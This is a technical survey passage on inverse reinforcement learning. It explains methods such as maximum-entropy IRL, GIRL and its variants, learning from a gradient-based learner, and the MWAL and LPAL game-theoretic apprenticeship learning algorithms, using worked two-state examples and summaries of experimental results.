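A penalty on large rewards gives a finite answer. With three correct actions, β = 2, and independent standard Gaussian priors on r_A and r_B, the maximum is at d = 1.29. Wulfmeier and colleagues similarly apply weight decay to their network's parameters. As with Ng and Russell's linear program, the size of d then depends partly on the analyst's choice of penalty.

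An expert who makes mistakes provides more information. If it picks the better action three times in four, the best fit satisfies

1/(1 + exp(−βγd)) = 3/4, so βγd = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

With β = 2 this gives d = 1.10, and with β = 10 it gives d = 0.22. Because β and d appear only as a product, more demonstrations in this world cannot determine their separate values. If we now add a penalty of 0.3 to each move, moving to B is better under the first estimate, but staying in A is better under the second.

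### Updating the policy and the reward together

All these methods run the planner after every change to the reward. Neu and Szepesvári called this a significant barrier and suggested a remedy: since a small change in the parameters usually causes a small change in the solution, the policy and the reward could improve side by side. Zeng and colleagues built such an algorithm for maximum-entropy IRL. Each round does the following:

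1. Compute the current policy's Q-values, including entropy, under the current reward.
2. Form a new policy with probabilities proportional to exp(Q).
3. Sample one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy.
4. Move θ in the direction of the difference between their discounted reward gradients.

Step 2 improves the policy once instead of solving the MDP, so step 4 uses trajectories from the wrong policy. Zeng and colleagues control this error by changing the reward slowly. If the reward stayed fixed, each round would multiply the error in the Q-values by at most γ. Changing the reward adds an error proportional to the size of its last step. With steps proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, the average policy error and the average squared length of the gradient both shrink at a rate of 1/√K. The theorem covers nonlinear rewards with bounded, smooth gradients. In the two-state world,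 the shortcut introduces no error if the learner starts from a random policy, because one improvement step gives the exact policy for any reward.

Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on five simulated robots, with one expert trajectory each. The better of its two versions beat f-IRL, the strongest rival, by 1% to 9% in every task. The gap was larger when they learned a reward on a four-legged robot and used it to train a disabled version of the same robot. The new policy scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL, 130 for an adversarial form of maximum-entropy IRL and −1 for IQ-Learn. Training on the true reward gave 320. They attribute IQ-Learn's failure to the way it derives rewards from Q-values that depend on the original robot's dynamics.

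The algorithm needs to try new policies in the environment. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) keeps the two-level structure but replaces the policy step with conservative Q-learning, a method for recorded data that avoids overestimating the value of actions the data do not cover.

### Replacing the search with classification and regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) avoids the search over rewards. It starts from the fact that, for a maximum-entropy expert with β = 1, the reward u(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) explains the behaviour perfectly. Under this reward, V is zero in every state, so the policy is exp(u) = π_E. An ordinary classifier that predicts the expert's actions can therefore supply one valid reward.

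Every other valid reward differs from u by potential shaping, so the analyst has to add a condition that selects one. The method lets the analyst fix the average reward in each state, g(s), under a chosen reference policy ν. The learner then solves

Q(s,a) = u(s,a) − g(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) ν(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′), summing over s′ and a′,

and reports r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ ν(b|s)Q(s,b) + g(s), summing over actions b. The equation is linear because ν is fixed, and the learner can solve it by repeated regression on recorded transitions.

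For the expert who chooses B three times in four, u is ln 0.75 = −0.29 for actions leading to B and ln 0.25 = −1.39 for actions leading to A. If the analyst declares that any action leading to A earns nothing, solving the equation gives Q-values of −1.67 and −2.77, so the reward for going to B is their difference, 1.10 or ln 3. The state-based reward r_A = 0, r_B = 2.20 produces the same behaviour when β = 1. Both rewards rank all policies identically in this world but can disagree once the dynamics change, so the analyst needs a condition that is true and can't choose one just for convenience.

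In simulations with 5 to 40 actions, the method's mean squared reward error stayed below 0.5. DeepPQR, an earlier method, depends on one reference action with a known reward. At 40 actions its error rose above 4 because that action had become rare in the data. The simulations supplied a correct condition on the reward, and they did not include the iterative likelihood methods. A nearly flawless expert is still a problem because log π_E goes to minus infinity as an action's probability goes to zero, and the error bound grows accordingly.

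### How many demonstrations the fit needs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how quickly the fitted reward improves with n expert trajectories. They study maximum-entropy IRL with linear rewards and a fixed number of time steps, and they minimise

V(s₀) − θ·μ̂_E,

where μ̂_E is the average feature total in the demonstrations and V(s₀) is averaged over starting states. The gradient of this loss is the learner's feature expectations minus the expert's, so descending it is the same as following the maximum-entropy gradient.

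They prove that the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier bounds on the excess loss shrank only as 1/√n, so with the new bound, ten times as many demonstrations reduce the guaranteed error by a factor of about 10 instead of 3.2. The squared error in the weights, measured with more emphasis on the directions that affect behaviour most, also shrinks as 1/n. The result holds even if no reward in the class explains the expert exactly, but it requires that different weights produce different behaviour. The sharper bound also needs a minimum number of demonstrations.

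They also prove that, when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no estimator can improve on this rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors. Direct imitation achieves the same rate when the expert's policy has a simple form. The statistical case for IRL is therefore strongest when the reward is simple and the policy is complicated. These theorems concern the amount of data, and fitting that data still takes just as much planning.

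### Local optima

For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get trapped in a poor local minimum. Several papers similarly claim that the likelihood is concave for such rewards. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states this without qualification, and Zeng and colleagues derive it from their duality theorem. The claim is correct for the expected likelihood, which averages over all the trajectories the expert might produce. It can fail for a finite record with random transitions, because the terms in V no longer cancel exactly.

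Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps and two states, x and y. From x, action a always leads to y, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. On the second step, action a earns θ_x in x or θ_y in y, and b earns nothing. In the only demonstration, the expert chooses b, lands in y, and then chooses a. A high θ_y explains the second action but makes the first look like a mistake, since a would have reached y for certain.

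The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at (θ_x, θ_y) = (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 halfway between them, so this loss is not convex. Gradient descent still does not get stuck in this example, because raising θ_x always lowers the loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both computationally tractable and statistically optimal when transitions are random.

A learner with a linear reward can safely follow the difference in feature expectations, because it is the gradient of the convex loss even when the likelihood is not concave. A learner that directly differentiates the likelihood of the recorded actions has no such guarantee.

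Neu and Szepesvári's squared error is not convex even in the two-state world, where it flattens out at both ends. With a linear reward, the logarithm of the Boltzmann likelihood based on Q* is the difference of two convex functions and can have several peaks. If the reward is a neural network, no objective keeps the guarantee, because the reward is no longer linear in the parameters. For such rewards, Zeng and colleagues' theorem establishes only that the gradient becomes small, which can also happen at a poor solution. The analyst can restart from several initial rewards and keep the best fit, but each restart repeats the whole computation.

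## Finding the reward that makes the expert's policy gradient vanish

Neu and Szepesvári's method and Zeng and colleagues' both have to keep updating a policy as the reward changes. Other gradient-based methods avoid this by using the expert's policy gradient, which is the derivative of the expert's expected return with respect to its policy parameters. If those parameters maximise the expected return under the true reward, no small change in them can raise that return, so the gradient is zero. The learner can therefore search for rewards that make the gradient zero, without computing an optimal policy for any of them.

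*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization* (Pirotta and Restelli, 2016) introduced an algorithm based on this idea, gradient inverse reinforcement learning (GIRL). Ratia and colleagues (2012) had used the same acronym for a different method, which maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations.

### From demonstrations to weights

Let η be the parameters of the policy. With a linear reward the return is w·μ(π_η), so the policy gradient is a weighted sum with one term per reward feature:

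∇J = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_q g_q,

where gᵢ is the derivative of the i-th feature expectation with respect to η. GIRL has three steps:

1. Choose a family of policies and fit η to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood.
2. Estimate each gᵢ from the expert's trajectories.
3. Find the weights that minimise ‖∇J‖², subject to being non-negative and summing to one.

Step 2 uses standard policy-gradient estimators. A typical one averages the following quantity over the trajectories:

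Σₜ γᵗ φᵢ(sₜ,aₜ) Σₗ ∇ log π_η(aₗ|sₗ), with the inner sum running over times l = 0 to t.

The policy gradient estimator credits each occurrence of a feature to the actions taken up to that moment. The environment's transition probabilities do not depend on the policy parameters η, so they drop out of the gradient, and the learner needs no model of the environment.

Suppose the policy has one parameter, and a small increase in it raises the first feature expectation at a rate of 3 and lowers the second at a rate of 1. The gradient vanishes when 3w₁ = w₂, so if the weights sum to 1, they are 0.25 and 0.75. The expert has stopped where a small further increase would lose as much reward from the second feature as it gained from the first, which reveals how the expert trades one feature against the other.

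GIRL therefore recovers a reward using no planner and no data beyond the demonstrations, but that reward depends on the policy fitted in step 1 and on the noise in step 2. To act on the reward, a user still has to run a planner once at the end.

The constraints in step 3 exclude the all-zero reward and fix the reward's scale. Pirotta and Restelli say the constraints lose no generality, but this is true only if the analyst knows the sign of every feature's weight. Listing a feature twice with opposite signs does not remove this requirement, because equal weights on the two copies cancel and give a gradient of zero.

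They also claim that the problem is convex whenever the reward is convex in its parameters. That holds for linear rewards but not in general. For example, the reward w²φ₁ + φ₂ is convex in w if φ₁ is never negative. But if the two features have policy gradients 1 and −1, the objective is (w² − 1)², which has minima at w = −1 and w = 1 and a peak between them.

### The constant reward returns

In the two-state world, suppose the expert chooses to be in B on the next step with probability p, whichever state it is in, and p = σ(η). Its feature expectations are 2 − p for A and p for B. They always add up to 2, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount:

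g_A = −p(1 − p), g_B = p(1 − p), and ∇J = p(1 − p)(r_B − r_A).

For an expert who chooses B three times in four, the gradient is 0.19d, where d = r_B − r_A as before. It vanishes only at d = 0, so GIRL returns equal weights of 0.5, a constant reward. The rewards (0, 1) and (1, 0) give gradients of 0.19 and −0.19. The sign is useful because it shows whether the expert would gain from choosing B or A more often. But the norm is 0.19 for both rewards, so GIRL treats them as equally bad.

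The problem gets worse as the expert becomes more reliable. The gradient is about 0.01d at p = 0.99 and zero for every reward at p = 1, including (1, 0), under which the expert does as badly as possible.

Ordinary return gives the expert no reason to choose A a quarter of the time, but the entropy bonus in maximum-entropy IRL does. With β = 2, the gradient of return plus that bonus vanishes at d = 1.10, the same value as in the likelihood fit.

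In an infinite-horizon problem, any constant feature has a gradient of zero, so GIRL can make the expert's policy gradient vanish by putting all the weight on that feature. A feature that never occurs in the demonstrations has the same effect. Pirotta and Restelli remove both kinds before fitting, along with features that are linear combinations of others. In PGIRL, the faster version of their algorithm, they check for linear dependence among the gradients and give the redundant features a weight of zero.

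In the two-state world, this step decides the answer. The two gradients are multiples of each other, so the analyst must drop one feature, and the remaining one receives a weight of 1. Dropping A gives the reward (0, 1), and dropping B gives (1, 0). By choosing which feature to drop, the analyst also chooses the sign of d, which the demonstrations could have supplied.

Removing unused features also causes a problem when the expert is careful. A driver who never crashes never triggers a crash feature, so the learner cannot estimate how much the driver dislikes crashing. Huang, Braghin and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Drive via Apprenticeship Learning and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had this problem when they applied GIRL to a person in a driving simulator. Their three features penalised stopping badly at a stop sign, speeding and harsh acceleration, and all three would have stayed at zero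 if the driving had been perfect. They therefore included 30 deliberately bad trajectories among the 150. GIRL returned weights of 0.55, 0.16 and 0.29, but the policy was fitted to a mixture of good and deliberately bad driving, which violates the assumption that the expert maximises its return.

### What the choice of policy family does

GIRL works best when the policy family forces the expert to compromise between objectives. Pirotta and Restelli tested it on the linear-quadratic regulator, a control task in which the agent is penalized for both its distance from a target and the effort of moving towards it. A parameter sets how strongly their expert reacts to that distance, and Gaussian noise of fixed size is added to its actions. A stronger reaction reduces the distance sooner but takes more effort, so the best strength lies between the extremes, where the gradients for distance and effort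 point in opposite directions. The noise causes no difficulty because the expert has no parameter that could reduce it.

If the policy family is too simple, the expert's gradient can vanish under a reward that the expert does not maximize. Suppose the expert in the two-state world earns 0.75 for each move from A to B and loses 0.25 each time it stays in B. If one parameter sets the probability of choosing B in both states, the return is 1.5p − p², which is highest at p = 0.75. The observed expert is then optimal within its family, although it could do better by leaving B whenever it arrived there. If each state has its own parameter, the gradient no longer vanishes, because the return would rise if the expert chose B more often in A and less often in B.

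Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this relationship exact for finite MDPs. If the policy has k parameters, the Q-functions that make its gradient vanish form a space of at least

max{|S||A| − k, |S|}

dimensions, for |S| states and |A| actions. Each useful parameter adds an equation that the reward must satisfy. In the two-state world, one shared parameter leaves at least three dimensions and one parameter per state leaves at least two. Further parameters cannot remove those two. If the expert sometimes takes every action, they consist of Q-functions that give both actions in a state the same value, so the expert is indifferent everywhere. The most flexible policy family thus brings back the uninformative rewards, while a rigid one can mistake its own limits for the expert's preferences.

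A zero gradient is also a necessary but not sufficient condition for optimality. If we reverse both signs in the last example, the return becomes p² − 1.5p. The gradient is still zero at p = 0.75, but this value of p now gives the lowest return.

Metelli and colleagues therefore add a test based on second derivatives. Their method, CR-IRL, constructs reward features from the fitted policy, keeps those for which the expert's parameters are at a maximum of expected return, and combines them so that small departures from those parameters reduce expected return as much as possible. It approximates this last step with a quick formula because the exact optimisation is too slow for most real problems. In a simulated taxi task with 100 expert trajectories, an agent learned faster from the resulting reward than from the true one, probably because the constructed reward measures how much better an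 action is than the expert's average in that state, which gives the agent immediate feedback. This result shows that the reward is useful for training in that environment, but not that it is the expert's own reward.

### Noise in the gradient

Pirotta and Restelli bound how far gradient errors can shift the weights. Suppose the estimate of every gᵢ is within ε of the truth, and let ρ be the radius of the largest ball that fits among the estimated gradients, with one dimension fewer than there are features. If the expert's reward really is linear in the features, then

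‖w_E − ŵ‖₂ ≤ √(2(1 − √(1 − (ε/ρ)²))).

The bound is 0.10 when ε is a tenth of ρ and 0.52 when ε is half of ρ. When ε reaches ρ, the bound is √2, the greatest possible distance between two sets of weights, so it guarantees nothing. In the two-state world, ρ is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.19 at p = 0.75 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. The noise in a gradient estimate shrinks more slowly, roughly with the square root of p(1 − p), so a nearly flawless expert must provide more trajectories for the same accuracy.

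GIRL's accuracy depends heavily on the gradient estimator. On the two-dimensional regulator, estimators that subtract a baseline to reduce noise did better with 10 trajectories than the plain versions did with 1,000. With a baseline, the error fell with more data in versions with up to 20 dimensions. GIRL had the expert's true policy parameters in these tests. In a one-dimensional version where it also had to fit the policy, the error still fell when the fitted policy was linear or cubic. With a more flexible policy built from five bell-shaped functions, one of the three estimators did not improve even with 1,000 trajectories.

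PGIRL is much faster than GIRL because it finds the weights by linear algebra instead of iterative search. With 1,000 trajectories on the five-dimensional regulator, PGIRL took about 1.7 seconds, while GIRL took 257 to 3,613 seconds. GIRL's running time grew with the amount of data, which suggests that it recalculated the gradients at each step of the search. This is unnecessary with a linear reward, so the gap probably overstates PGIRL's advantage.

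Another experiment tested PGIRL on the mountain-car task, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The expert took a random action 10% of the time. With very few samples, PGIRL's policies reached the goal sooner than those of four other methods, but two of these methods did better than PGIRL as the data grew. PGIRL's reward favoured a slower approach to the goal. This reward had 49 features, while the fitted policy had only nine parameters if the car had the usual three actions. Setting the gradient to zero gives one equation per policy parameter, which is too few to determine the reward weights, so the result also reflects the additional rule for choosing among solutions.

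GIRL treats every component of the gradient as equally reliable. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, weight the components by their estimation error. Their method, Σ-GIRL, treats the estimated gradients as a noisy reading of true gradients that some reward cancels exactly, and it looks for the reward that requires the most likely errors. The objective becomes

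ĝ(w)ᵀ C(w)⁻¹ ĝ(w),

where ĝ(w) is the estimated policy gradient under weights w and C(w) is its covariance. With one policy parameter, this is the square of the gradient measured in standard errors. Suppose one reward gives a gradient of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.4, and another gives 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02. GIRL prefers the second because 0.1 is smaller. Σ-GIRL prefers the first, since 0.2 is only half a standard error from zero while 0.1 is five. This uses the data better, but it can also favour a reward simply because its gradient is hard to measure.

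The new objective is generally not convex, so the search may stop at a poor solution. If only the expert's weights cancel the true gradients, and the covariance is known, the bound on the expected error shrinks as 1/√n for n trajectories. On a two-dimensional regulator whose expert was much noisier in one direction than the other, Σ-GIRL recovered better weights than GIRL. In a continuous gridworld, Σ-GIRL came very close to the true weights with 30 trajectories. GIRL also did reasonably well there, but two other methods that avoid planning did much worse.

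### Grouping experts by what they want

Σ-GIRL can also sort experts into groups, because it assigns a likelihood to each expert's data under any reward. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability that each expert belongs to each group, which is proportional to the group's current share of experts times the likelihood of that expert's data under the group's reward. It then refits each group's reward, weighting each expert's data by the probability that the expert belongs to that group.

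Ramponi and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with puddles. Some experts walked straight through the puddles to the goal, while others avoided them by going either up or down first. The algorithm grouped the two detours together despite their different paths, and its grouping was more accurate than that of a likelihood-based method from *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011). It took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, while the likelihood-based method took 61 to 93. Grouping also improved the recovered reward. Σ-GIRL could not recover the right weights from only the experts who went up first, but it could once it added the data from those who went down.

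Another experiment applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts, modelling each decision to repost a tweet or ignore it. The method sorted the accounts into three groups that differed in the weight they gave to a tweet's popularity, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.78. The group with the highest weight contained a bot, a company and two human-resources managers, which makes sense for accounts that promote something. But no one knows the users' real motives, and the analysts set the number of groups and assumed that a user saw each available tweet with probability 0.01. The experiment shows that the method can produce plausible groups from recorded data alone.

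Each expert in this model has one intention. *Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Intention, Unlabeled, and Overlapping Demonstrations* addresses the case where several intentions share some demonstrations.

### Watching an agent learn

A finished expert has a gradient of zero, but an agent that is still learning does not, and the way its policy changes indicates what it is trying to achieve. It also visits bad states that an expert would avoid. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the agent follows its policy gradient, so that each update satisfies

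η_{t+1} − η_t = α_t(w₁g₁ + … + w_q g_q),

where α_t is the learning rate and the gᵢ are the feature gradients at η_t. Their method, LOGEL, finds the weights that best fit this equation over all observed updates. If the learning rates are known, this is ordinary least squares and has an explicit solution.

In the two-state world, suppose the agent starts with η = 0, so it chooses at random and its gradient is 0.25d. If the learning rate is 1 and η rises to 0.25, then d = 1. If η falls to −0.25 instead, then d = −1. One update therefore determines both the sign and the size of d. It does not determine the sum r_A + r_B, so the least-squares problem has many solutions. When d = 1, a small penalty on large weights selects (−0.5, 0.5).

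Observers usually see only trajectories, in which case LOGEL fits a policy to those from each stage and alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights. It cannot recover the reward's overall scale this way, because doubling the reward and halving every learning rate predicts the same updates. Errors in the gradients also bias the result. According to the theory, more updates cannot remove this bias, but it had no visible effect in the experiments.

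The first tests used a gridworld with five regions worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the agent's policy parameters, it recovered the reward weights from a single update if it had enough trajectories, or from several updates with five short trajectories each. When the parameters were hidden, LOGEL still recovered the weights for all four kinds of learning agent tested, though only one followed the policy gradient directly. Learning from a Learner, a 2019 method by Jacq and colleagues, assumes the agent values randomness as well as reward. It failed on the policy-gradient agent and needed more updates than LOGEL for two of the others.

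In the last experiment, the agents learned two tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, moving an arm to a target (Reacher) and making a one-legged robot move forward (Hopper). The observers saw updates 10 to 20, since the earlier ones were too noisy, and then trained new agents on the rewards they had inferred. LOGEL's reward worked in both tasks, though agents learned more slowly from it in Reacher. The rival method did not find an effective reward for Hopper. But Ramponi and colleagues gave LOGEL a short list of relevant features, such as the distance Hopper had moved since the previous step, while the rival learned its reward with a neural network. Some of LOGEL's advantage may therefore come from the features.

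## A zero-sum game between policy and reward

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng's does, also repeats the expert's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) avoids this by treating the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the reward under which that policy does worst relative to the expert's.

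### The payoff and the value of the game

The reward is again linear, with features between −1 and 1. The opponent may choose any weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The apprentice chooses a mixture ψ of deterministic policies. The payoff is the apprentice's value minus the expert's, and the value of the game is the highest payoff the apprentice can guarantee:

v* = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

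Each player is choosing a probability distribution over a finite list: deterministic policies for the apprentice, features for the opponent. The payoff is linear in each distribution. Under these conditions, von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the two players to move in either order without changing the value:

v* = min_w max_ψ [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

The second form shows that v* is at least zero, because for any reward the opponent fixes, some deterministic policy is optimal and so does at least as well as the expert.

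It also connects the game to IRL. For fixed weights, the inner maximum is the amount by which the expert falls short of optimal, so v* is the expert's shortfall under the most favourable admissible reward. If v* is zero, the opponent's optimal weights are exactly the admissible rewards that make the expert optimal from the given starting states. If v* is positive, no such rewards exist.

In the two-state world, let one feature mark state A and the other mark state B. The agent starts in A, and the expert moves to B and stays there.

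| Apprentice's policy | Feature expectations (A, B) | Payoff with all weight on A | Payoff with all weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | (2, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Move to B and stay | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B | (4/3, 2/3) | 1/3 | −1/3 |

If the apprentice spends more time in A than the expert does, the opponent can put all the weight on B and make the payoff negative. The apprentice's best choice is therefore the expert's policy, and v* = 0. The opponent can hold the apprentice's payoff to zero with any weights that satisfy w_B ≥ w_A. These weights form the feasible reward set again, restricted to non-negative weights that sum to one, and the set still includes the constant reward (0.5, 0.5).

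Now suppose B's indicator is the only feature and the expert alternates between the states. The expert's feature expectation is 2/3, but an apprentice that moves to B and stays there gets 1. The value of the game is 1/3, so the apprentice outperforms the expert with a policy the expert never demonstrated. A feature-matching learner would aim to match the expert's 2/3.

### Multiplicative weights, line by line

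A linear program can solve a small matrix game, but this matrix has a column for every deterministic policy, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Syed and Schapire use a method that Freund and Schapire developed for very large games. It never writes out the matrix, because in each round it needs only the best policy for the current weights, which a planner can find. Their algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), runs for T rounds:

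1. Estimate μ_E from the demonstrations. Set c = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)), where k is the number of features, and set W(i) = 1 for every feature i.
2. Divide each W(i) by their total to get the weights w.
3. Run the planner to find an optimal policy π_t for the reward w·φ.
4. Compute the feature expectations of π_t.
5. Give each feature the score G(i) = [(1 − γ)(μᵢ(π_t) − μ_E,i) + 2]/4, which always lies between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means that π_t equals the expert on that feature.
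6. Multiply W(i) by c^G(i), and return to step 2 for the next round.
7. After T rounds, return the mixture that draws each of the T policies with equal probability.

Since c is less than 1, a feature on which the latest policy did well loses more weight than one on which it did badly. The next reward therefore gives a larger share of the weight to the features on which that policy did badly.

With 100 rounds in the two-state world, c is 0.895. The weights start at 0.5 each, so every policy is optimal, and the planner may return "stay in A". The scores are then 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, and the weights shift to 0.493 and 0.507. B now has the higher reward, so the planner returns the expert's policy in the second round. That policy scores 0.5 on both features, so the weights stop changing, and the planner returns the same policy in the remaining 98 rounds. The final mixture stays in A with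 probability 0.01. Its feature expectations are (1.01, 0.99), so it can fall short of the expert by at most 0.01.

### Fewer rounds and a one-sided guarantee

Syed and Schapire prove that, with enough rounds and demonstrations, the mixture satisfies

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

with high probability. For a given accuracy, MWAL needs O(ln k) rounds, whereas the bound for Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm is O(k ln k). Both algorithms call the planner once per round and evaluate the policy it returns, so a round costs about the same in each. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples MWAL's bound and multiplies the projection algorithm's by more than 100. In both cases, halving ε at least quadruples the bound.

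These worst-case bounds may be poor predictors of typical running times. Abbeel and Ng ran their algorithm for only 30 rounds in a driving simulator with 15 features. MWAL's theorem also requires fewer demonstrations, but Syed and Schapire don't claim this as an advantage because they believe the same analysis would apply to the projection algorithm.

The projection algorithm guarantees that the learner will be neither much worse nor much better than the expert. Abbeel and Ng state their theorem as a lower bound, but their proof bounds the difference in both directions. The upper bound applies to the mixture that best matches the expert, so a person who inspects the individual policies may still find a better one. MWAL's guarantee has no upper bound, and v* raises its lower bound.

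The error ε has to cover approximate planning, errors in the feature expectations, truncated trajectories and any failure of the features to express the true reward. The last of these contributes 2ε_R/(1 − γ), where ε_R is the largest error in any state's reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 per state can add 0.2 to ε.

### Learning from bad drivers

Syed and Schapire compared the two algorithms in a simulator of a three-lane highway. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and 0.5 otherwise, and the off-road feature worked the same way. The speed feature was 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for the three possible speeds. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions, while the other drove slowly, hit cars on purpose and left the road.

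| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

With the bad expert, v* is positive because the apprentice does better on all three features. With the fast expert, v* is zero because no policy can beat that expert on speed. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement over the fast expert, yet MWAL more than halved the collisions.

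Syed (2010) offers an explanation in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*. Many policies can share the best worst-case margin. Among these, a lexicographically optimal policy has the largest second-worst margin, then the largest third-worst among those still tied, and so on. Syed proves that the multiplicative-weights method converges to such a policy under certain technical conditions.

In the version without an expert, the analyst sets μ_E to zero, and the apprentice maximises its own worst-case value. Syed and Schapire call the result the best policy for the worst-case reward, but slow and medium-speed driving have the same worst case. A slow driver who avoids collisions and stays on the road scores 0.5 on every feature at each step, and driving at medium speed raises only the speed feature, so the lowest score is still 0.5. MWAL probably chose medium speed because the algorithm always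 leaves some weight on every feature, including speed.

### Where the improvement comes from

MWAL can beat a bad expert because the analyst has specified the sign of each feature. With non-negative weights, a state that scores at least as high as another on every feature must have at least as high a reward. In the driving test, MWAL's results were the same with the bad expert as with no expert, so its improvement over the expert came from the features rather than the demonstrations.

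An analyst who does not know a feature's sign can list both the feature and its negative. Syed proves that an optimal apprentice must then match the expert exactly on that feature. If the apprentice accumulated more of the feature than the expert, it would accumulate less of the negated version. The opponent could then put all the weight on the negated version and make the payoff negative, but an optimal apprentice can guarantee a payoff of at least zero.

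In the two-state example, let B be the only feature and let the expert alternate between the states. Adding the negative of B's indicator as a second feature reduces v* from 1/3 to 0, so the apprentice must match the expert's 2/3, as it would under Abbeel and Ng's method. The computational advantage remains, because doubling the number of features adds only 0.69 to ln k.

Using a separate indicator feature for every state also rules out any improvement on the expert, even without negated features. The indicators sum to one in each state, so equal weights give a constant reward, under which no policy can beat the expert. v* can be positive only if the analyst chooses features that exclude constant rewards.

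If the analyst gets a feature's sign wrong, the apprentice can do worse than it would by imitating the expert. Suppose the true reward is (1, 0) and the expert rightly stays in A, but B's indicator is the only feature. The value of the game is then 1, and the apprentice moves to B and stays there. Under the true reward, it earns 1 instead of the expert's 2. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply, because the features cannot express the true reward. A large v* may therefore mean that the expert is poor or that the features are wrong, and the game provides no way to tell which.

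The optimal mixture of policies also depends on the units of the features. Suppose a cautious policy beats the expert by 1 on speed and 3 on safety, while a bold policy beats it by 3 on speed and 1 on safety. The apprentice should use each policy half the time, which gives a margin of 2 on both features. If the analyst doubles the speed feature, safety becomes the weaker margin, so the apprentice should use the cautious policy five times in six and drive more slowly. Syed shows that lexicographically optimal policies are unaffected by some changes of units, but not all.

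### The same game as a linear program

An agent following MWAL's mixture picks one policy at random at the start and keeps to it. The guarantee holds only on average over that choice, and the policies in the mixture may behave very differently. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) solves the game with a linear program that returns a single stationary policy. Abbeel and Ng had suggested a similar approach as future work.

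As in the linear program for BROIL, the main variables, x(s,a), are discounted counts of how often the agent takes each action in each state. With p₀(s) as the probability of starting in s, the program, called LPAL, is

maximise v

subject to

v ≤ Σ φᵢ(s)x(s,a) − μ_E,i for every feature i, summing over s and a

Σ x(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ T(s|s′,a)x(s′,a) for every state s, summing over a on the left and over s′ and a on the right

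x(s,a) ≥ 0.

The first constraint applies to each feature separately, which is enough because the opponent always has a worst-case choice that puts all the weight on one feature. The second keeps the visits consistent with the dynamics by requiring that visits to each state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a)/Σ x(s,b), summing over actions b.

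The same formula turns any mixture into a stationary policy with the same value. Take an even mixture of "stay in A" and "move to B and stay" in the two-state world. The expected discounted number of times the agent chooses to stay in A is 1, and the number of times it chooses to leave is 0.5. The equivalent stationary policy therefore stays in A with probability 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would give 1/2, which produces different feature expectations.

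Syed and colleagues measured how long each algorithm took to reach 95% of an optimal expert's value on gridworlds. LPAL was between 2.5 and 101 times faster than the fastest version of MWAL. The smallest speedup was on a 256-by-256 grid with 64 features, where LPAL took 589 seconds and MWAL took 1,470. The largest was on a 48-by-48 grid with a feature for every cell, where LPAL took 11 seconds and MWAL took 1,128.

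MWAL did better when the expert was poor. In a driving simulator, Syed and colleagues used three experts, each optimal on one feature and mediocre on the others, and measured average performance over 10,000 random sets of true weights.

| Expert | Expert's value | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

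No policy could average more than 6.67 if the weights summed to one, so the experimenters probably drew them without normalising. This would scale all the averages equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

LPAL and MWAL have the same guarantee, but v* is again zero for these experts, so LPAL accepts any policy that is at least as good as the expert on every feature. Syed and colleagues describe this as LPAL failing to break ties well. Syed suggests that MWAL's lexicographic behaviour explains the difference between the two algorithms. A second linear program could address the problem directly by maximising the sum of the margins while holding the worst margin at its maximum.

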